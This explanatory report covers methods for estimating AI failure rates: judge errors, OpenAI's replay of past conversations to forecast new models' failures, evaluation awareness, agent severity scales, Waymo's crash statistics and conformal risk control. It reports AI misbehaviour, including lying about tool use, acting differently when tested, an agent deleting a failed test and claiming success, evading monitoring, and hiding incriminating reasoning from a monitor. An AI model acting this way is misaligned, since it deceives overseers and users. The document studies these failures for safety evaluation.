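The 74% figure for Llama-3.1-8B depends on the StrongREJECT judge, which scored 10,000 answers per query. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 7,400, a safe model would also score about 74%. In the audit described earlier, people considered most of the outputs flagged by StrongREJECT harmless. Those outputs came from attacks, so the error rate may differ here. Importance sampling does not remove such errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer as harmful.

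Some of the flagged answers may also be of little use to anyone. Angell and colleagues quote the start of an answer about making a fake ID, which received the lowest score that still counted as harmful. The excerpt includes a warning that this is illegal and an offer of only "general steps". If 10,000 people asked and one received that text, the expected harm would be close to zero, especially if the same steps were easy to find online.

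A determined attacker can send the same forbidden request 10,000 times, but must then pick out the useful answer. Software can easily discard the refusals. Telling correct instructions from wrong ones is harder, and an attacker who could do so reliably might not need the model's help. The provider may also notice the repeated requests. For instructions that could help kill many people, even a small chance that the attacker succeeds may be unacceptable.

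Rare failures matter more when an output can do harm without anyone selecting it first. If a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose once in 10,000 answers and a million patients each ask one question, about 100 will receive that advice and have no reason to doubt it. An agent that deletes a company's records once in 10,000 tasks does the damage as soon as it acts.

Before reporting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, testers should have people read the flagged answers. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary samples from a query will contain only a handful of flagged answers. Importance sampling may produce hundreds, but reviewers can start with those with the largest weights, since they contribute most to the estimate.

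## Replaying real conversations before release

The most realistic test prompts are those real users have already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past ChatGPT conversations with newer OpenAI models, predicted failure rates from the new answers, and compared the predictions with the rates in real use. None of the benchmark scores or attack success rates described so far has been checked against real use in this way.

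The method, called deployment simulation, has six steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Freeze the instructions for the model that judges the answers.
5. Use the share of answers that the judge flags in each category as the forecast.
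6. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. They finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but analyzed the earlier releases in hindsight.

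The sample excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attachments, and traffic from coding agents and other companies' software. The forecasts may therefore not hold for people's most sensitive questions, which they may well ask in temporary chats, or for hospitals, which would probably use the model through an enterprise account or their own software.

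Replays also can't detect very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest detectable rate at about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, developers need red teaming or the extrapolation methods of the previous section.

### Forecasts against two baselines

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 answers.

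| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

According to OpenAI, the median error across all the releases was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high.

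Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models fail. Both methods cover three releases and nine content categories, which gives 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, compared with seven for the older test. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed all the prompts and the test therefore predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine times, so neither did much better than guessing.

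A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to measure how often a predicted change comes true. Judging by the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases, and ten of those rates moved in the predicted direction. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide what to check before release.

The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but almost any sensible forecast will correlate well, because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others and their order stays roughly the same from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation based on the published figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would not change.

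That assumption was the harder baseline to beat. For the formal comparison, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty. If p is the forecast rate and the judge flags K of N real answers:

penalty = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The penalty is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true rate, and it is large when the forecast is near zero for something that does happen. The simulation had a lower penalty than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was higher. The test gave p = 0.66, which is no evidence of an advantage.

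Fabricated facts and calculator hacking account for most of that loss, although the good forecast for lying about tools nearly offset one of them. A forecast ten times too low is penalised about 70 times as heavily for fabricated facts as for extremism, because fabricated facts are 70 times as common. The score therefore mainly measures how well a method predicts common failures, and a developer who cares most about the most serious failures should look at those categories separately.

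The simulation's record against the older test also depends on which version of the forecasts one uses:

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against the older test |
|---|---|---|
| Registered around release, in March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised in April, before anyone saw the outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the researchers saw the outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

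The April revision followed improvements to the simulation. The last row corrects two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues disclose these changes and write that the final 0.047 is not confirmatory. The forecasts OpenAI had around release did not clearly beat either baseline.

A developer could combine the old rates with the simulation by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment, that would have given 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 ≈ 54 per 100,000, much closer to the real 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. Over the nine content categories, the typical error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the direct forecasts and 1.6 for the old rates. Nine categories are too few to establish that the combined method is more accurate, but it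 is easy to try on the next release.

### Changed users or an unfaithful replay

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer than under GPT-5.2, but it tripled. A developer who relied on the forecast would have been falsely reassured.

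Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the automated search can find new failures. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it before release. But this is only one fairly common failure, found in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the search found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more than about three times per 100,000 answers, assuming the search catches anything that appears at least ten times.

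A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real service. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

Only the conversations differ in the left-hand ratio, so it measures the effect of changed users. The right-hand ratio compares the replay with the real service on the same kind of conversation, so it measures the effect of the test environment. The two effects can partly cancel.

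The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Since the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a mismatch, since fixed, between the software they used to generate the answers and the software of the live service.

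This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the shift in users was mild, since these were successive chat models released months apart to much the same public. The result is weak evidence about a model that has new tools or is used for new kinds of work, and the researchers warn against applying it to such models.

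Failure rates also varied while a single model was in service, and the median variation was larger than the median change from one model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were for days 7 to 21 after release, so a hospital that adopted the model six months later could see different rates. Using only the most recent conversations might make forecasts more accurate.

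The replay also tests only one answer from the new model. The earlier turns come from a conversation with the old model, so the method can't show how users react to the new one or how its mistakes build up. Replaying several turns did not improve the forecasts in preliminary trials, though conversations about suicide could be an exception.

This comparison can't reveal the judge's errors, because the same judge produces both the forecast and the real rate. If it wrongly flags ten harmless answers per 100,000 both before and after release, the two rates will agree even though both are too high.

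### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a kind of distribution shift, because test inputs contain signs of a test that are missing in real use.

Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors read the reasoning the model wrote while producing the transcripts.

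| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Across all the ordinary tests, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". By this measure, the replayed conversations were about as realistic as real traffic.

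Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. The 26.8% for scheming tests also comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 44%. Eight of the other tests had a rate of zero.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially changed its success rate, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose could therefore fail more often in the test than in use.

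Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows the opposite effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in one environment that tempts agents to cheat, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% after the tester added a line calling the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, chosen because it seemed most likely to show a difference. Still, because the effect can go in either direction, a developer can't correct a test score for awareness by adding a fixed margin.

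Developers would have to measure how awareness of being tested affects each model's behaviour, and so far they mostly report how common that awareness is. Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal state linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card, the safety report published with a release, gives little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

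Replayed conversations may also be losing their advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time. The rate was 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra may have noticed flaws in the replay, or it may suspect tests more often everywhere. OpenAI could find out by measuring the rate in Astra's real traffic, where a rate also close to 10% would mean that the replay is a fair imitation.

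Models' awareness of being tested is unlikely to become less of a problem in newer versions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's transcripts in its own tests, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card, which reports still more signs of awareness in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

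### Simulated tools and a scale of severity

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to systems that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools.

For about 120,000 coding tasks by the company's own staff, the researchers gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation of each task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The original conversation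 helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, and a new kind of dangerous action may well begin that way. In the later replay with GPT-6 Astra, the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time.

Like AILuminate's overall grade, the forecasts for ChatGPT have no measure of severity. For Astra, OpenAI added levels from 0 to 4 and compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks:

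| Severity of flagged behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, such as overstating success | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3, such as deleting cloud data without asking | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |
| 4, part of a broader misaligned plan | 0 | 0 |

The levels matter because fewer than 1 in 200 of Astra's flags were at level 3, so a single failure rate would have given almost no information about the serious cases. The drop from 73 to 34 is too large to be due to chance. There were no level 4 flags, but by the rule of three, this shows only that their rate is probably below 1 in 18,000 tasks.

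But the scale can't be used to calculate expected harm. Level 3 covers anything a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, from a lost folder to a leaked customer database. Level 4 depends more on the model's intentions than on the damage. OpenAI treats the results as an extra signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

Some of Astra's improvement may also come from the monitor, which judges behaviour largely by the model's written reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so Astra could be flagged less often without behaving better. Checking the forecast after release with the same monitor would not settle this, because it would miss the same behaviour in real use. People could review a sample of both models' actions without the reasoning,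 although some kinds of deception are hard to recognise from actions alone.

### Public conversations for outside testers

Only a developer has its users' recent conversations. To see what an outsider could do without them, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on much weaker models.

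Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty-related categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

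An average error of 2.44 is too large to detect a 1.5-fold change, but small enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000. That is more than an outsider could learn from most benchmarks. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because all its conversations come from ChatGPT, and nobody has yet checked such forecasts against another developer's real traffic.

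Public data on coding agents now exist too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and some from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete.

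These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's much lower 0.135% for severity 3, because OpenAI scored only the final turn of each task, Zhang counted whole sessions, and they defined severe cases differently. Zhang's figures also describe agents already in use. To forecast a new agent's behaviour from the same sessions, outside testers would have to rebuild the files and tools each session depended on.

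## Crash rates of driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can measure the safety of its cars by counting crashes that hurt someone, so it doesn't need a judge to decide whether an output looked unsafe. It divides that count by the miles its cars drove without a human driver and compares the rate with that of human drivers in the same places. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

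### How Waymo builds the rate

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)

Waymo draws its crash data from reports that federal rules require it to file. The data include crashes regardless of who caused them, and each crash's severity is that of the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the 95% intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts.

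| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Comparing all reported crashes would be unfair to Waymo, because it has to report much smaller bumps than most people would report to the police. In 41% of its reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

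The human benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. For injury crashes, it assumes that 32% are never reported to the police, so it divides the reported rate by 0.68. The true share is uncertain and may differ between cities, and the intervals above don't include that uncertainty. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

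The human benchmark also has to count the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's records give the rate per vehicle, so dividing national crashes by national mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

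The average depends on where the cars drive:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |

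San Francisco accounts for less than a third of the miles but more than half of the expected human crashes, so it raises the average. If Waymo expanded mainly into cities like Los Angeles, the overall reduction would shrink even if its cars drove as they do now.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, so the estimate has changed little while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo also had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the general driving population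 over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the difference.

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund. Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes and depends on the researchers' judgement. If they had classed 20% more Waymo crashes as reportable, the figure would have been 62%.

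The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and a 71% reduction in Los Angeles, whereas Waymo's injury figures show a much larger reduction in San Francisco than in Los Angeles. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so their results need not match, but the overall reduction looks much more reliable than the figure for any single city.

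### What 271 million miles can settle

In 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. Americans then died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the argument behind the rule of three gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that its rate is no higher:

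n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has almost reached that distance, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes how a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. The crash killed someone in one of the cars, which then bumped an empty Waymo. Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human benchmark also includes blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to include the crash.

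Each death increases the distance needed. The last column below gives the chance that a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate would have at most that many deaths over that distance.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show parity | Chance that a much safer fleet succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% |
| 3 | 711 million | 93% |

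A smaller advantage takes far more miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. These mileages are rough guides for Waymo, because the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all vehicles and roads in 2013, including motorcycles and freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test its effect on deaths.

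The mileage so far is enough to settle whether driverless cars have fewer crashes than human drivers that cause injuries, airbag deployments or, with all the cities combined, serious injuries. It is not enough to settle this for serious injuries in every individual city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have none by chance.

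There may be enough data fairly soon to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would drive another 275 million miles in about 18 months.

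### Freeway closures

The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

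This was the second freeway pause of the year. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had paused freeway driving in May over the same problem, and in June reported that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. The DMV concluded that the corrective measures had not worked.

Waymo says nobody was hurt and no vehicle collided in the construction closure, so even a crash rate that included freeways would not have reflected what happened there. If a worker had been standing in the way, the result could have been a fatal crash. Waiting for injury statistics would have meant waiting until people were hurt, so the DMV was right to act on the incidents themselves.

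Including freeways in the average would not have helped much either. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a work zone, where human drivers have their usual 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless car has 50 times as many. Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69, and the reduction would still round to 82%. Weighting by area can correct for a different mix of familiar streets, but not for a kind of situation the cars have never encountered. Data on snow is also lacking, since none of the five cities gets much of it.

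Software failures also tend to repeat, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. Three Waymos entered the same closure, whereas most other drivers still stop when one person misreads a closure. The usual confidence intervals treat crashes as independent events, so they could be too narrow when many cars share a flaw.

### Pooling miles across software updates

Waymo combines miles from all its software releases, although a new release may drive better or worse than the old ones. The company reasonably argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Waymo drove roughly a third of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026.

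But a pooled rate responds slowly to a bad update. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes. After ten million miles, or about three weeks of driving, it would have had about 13 injury crashes instead of seven, but the pooled rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.70. A company that looked at the new release separately might notice the extra injury crashes. It could not detect a doubling in the rate of serious injuries, because the expected number over those miles would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2.

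For this reason, Waymo approves new releases by testing them against its own acceptance criteria, and uses the crash record only afterward to check that process.

### Accuracy and collisions in a trajectory test

Tests before release need a substitute measure for crashes, and the choice of measure can change which software looks best. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) used about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes to test models that predict where road users will go next. To create a distribution shift, the study ranked the scenes by how much danger the car had to anticipate, trained the models on the 85% with the least danger and tested them on the rest.

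Each model made six predictions of a path. The error below is the distance between the final position in the best prediction and the true final position. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 cm of the path another road user took.

| Model | Error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.36 m | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 3.35 m | 3.2% |
| MTR | 3.52 m | 7.0% |
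| SceneTransformer | 4.14 m | 7.8% |
| Naive model | 11.29 m | 5.3% |

Wayformer was the most accurate, but its predicted paths collided twice as often as AutoBot's and more often than those of the naive model, which received no information about the road or other traffic. The accuracy and collision rankings also differed on familiar scenes, so the shift did not cause the mismatch. The shift raised the average collision rate by 26% and the average error by 11%.

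These collisions are overlaps between predicted and recorded paths, not actual crashes, and a real car would keep updating its plan. The naive model's score may be partly due to predicting paths through places where nobody was driving. This collision rate is therefore not a simple replacement for accuracy, but a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed most of the added danger.

### Disputes over the comparison

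Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that driverless cars make mistakes people would not, such as driving into floodwater or through an active crime scene. In *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument, Piper (2026) replies that the important question is whether such mistakes are more frequent than the human mistakes the cars avoid. Piper argues that, by most measures, Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do.

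Piper is right about total harm on the streets where Waymo already drives. A city that wants fewer injuries should not reject a large reduction because the remaining crashes are strange. Zipper's examples matter more for predicting crashes elsewhere, since an unfamiliar kind of mistake that is rare on those streets may be more common on new ones.

Another dispute is about which human drivers to compare with. Miller discusses a report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans, which found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, including the one in San Francisco, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Without the San Francisco crash, the reported ratio would have been 1.0. The two rates also come from different cities.

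The report's comparator is still reasonable, because robotaxis will mostly replace professional drivers. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and a weaker comparator makes any system look better, as happened in the medical benchmark NOHARM, where the comparator was doing nothing. Waymo replies that there is no public data on both crashes and mileage for ride-hail or sober drivers that covers enough outcomes. A regulator could require ride-hail companies to publish this data.

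Other driverless-car companies can't yet be compared with human drivers in public data even as Waymo can, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily reports its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for people, but not whether a company's cars crash too often.

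### What text outputs lack

A crash happens at a known time and place, and sensors, police and insurers often record it. If a chatbot's advice leads someone to stay at home with a heart attack, the harm occurs hours later, and the developer doesn't see it. Even a known death would be hard to attribute to the advice, because the person may have ignored it or been likely to die anyway.

Driving can also be measured in miles for both people and machines. A mile on a given street is a similar task for both, while a chatbot user may ask for a recipe in one message and a drug dose in the next. Decades of records show how often human drivers crash, but no comparable records exist of how often friends, search engines or doctors give harmful advice.

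Some text-based systems could be compared with humans in a similar way. A health service could link consultations with a medical chatbot to hospital records, count deaths and late emergency admissions per 100,000 consultations, and compare them with those of a telephone nurse line. It would need patients' consent and would have to account for sicker people choosing one service over the other, ideally by assigning patients at random. Deaths would be rare, as they are in driving, so the first useful results would probably concern late admissions.

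## Statistical guarantees and the assumption they rest on

The metrics so far measure how often a finished system fails. A developer can also start from an acceptable failure rate and make the system cautious enough to stay below it. Conformal risk control does this with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any model. But the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the labelled cases used to set the level of caution, so distribution shift can break it.

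### The rank of the next patient

The method grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. For example, suppose a model reads a patient's symptoms and assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. A developer collects a calibration set of 999 past cases with known diagnoses and scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis.

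If the 1,000 cases, including the new patient, are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change the probabilities, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 lowest. Nobody knows the patient's diagnosis yet, but the developer can list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the 900th lowest in the calibration set. The list has at least a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis.

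This version is called split conformal prediction because the calibration cases are separate from those used to train the model. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the short proof. With a worse model, 90% of the lists still contain the right answer (90% coverage), but the lists are longer.

### From coverage to expected loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea from missed diagnoses to other kinds of loss. The loss must have a largest possible value, B, and must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose a chatbot answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. The developer computes the average loss on n calibration cases at each threshold and picks the least cautious one for which:

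n/(n+1) × average loss + B/(n+1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest expected loss the developer will accept. The left side is the average loss over n + 1 cases if the next case turns out as badly as possible. If this worst-case average is at most α, so is the actual average. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss is the actual average.

The proof must account for the developer choosing the threshold without seeing the next case. Someone who had seen all n + 1 losses would have chosen the same threshold or a less cautious one. Since loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, the developer's threshold is at least as safe.

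With n = 999, α = 0.01 and B = 1, the rule becomes (failures + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so it allows at most nine failures. If the worst error instead counts as 24, as in the medical benchmark NOHARM, B/(n+1) is 0.024, which exceeds 0.01 even if the calibration set contains no errors. The rule cannot certify any setting until n reaches 2,399, and at that size it allows no errors. Allowing one severe error requires 4,799 cases. Graver harms require more data because the same α is now a stricter limit. An average loss of 0.01 permits at most one severe error in 2,400 cases.

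When no setting qualifies, the method uses the most cautious one, and the proof assumes that this setting is safe. It may not be safe for medical advice, since most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. If 1% of users have an emergency and declining to answer them is assigned a loss of 24, a chatbot that declines every question has an average loss of 0.24.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B if loss can rise with caution. They restore the guarantee by replacing each case's loss at a given setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but the average loss in the example then cannot fall below 0.24. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this method with a milder one that adjusts only the average loss. The milder method inflates the loss less, but its guarantee holds only as the sample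 grows without limit, and it would not get below 0.24 here either. The developer first needs a safe fallback, such as an immediate handover to a nurse.

### What a single calibration set promises

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee applies to the expected loss, averaged over possible calibration sets as well as future cases. A hospital has only one calibration set, so its true failure rate can exceed the target. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the chosen threshold will have a true failure rate above 1% about 46% of the time, and above 1.6% about 5% of the time.

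Experiments show the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a model that outlines polyps in medical images to miss at most 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, nearly half of the splits exceeded 10%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which applies the method to problem-solving language models, notes that a measured rate above the target does not contradict the guarantee. A hospital that wants 95% confidence that its own failure rate meets the target should allow at most four failures in 999 cases, not nine.

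The guarantee also covers only the loss as labelled. If a judge model supplies the labels and misses a fifth of all failures, the true failure rate could be 1.25% when the certified rate is 1%.

### Reweighting for a known shift

If only the mix of inputs changes, Tibshirani and colleagues can restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration case. The weight is the density ratio, which expresses how many times as common that kind of case is in use as in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the corresponding rule for expected loss, where wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i and w is the weight of the new case:

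(Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w × B) / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α

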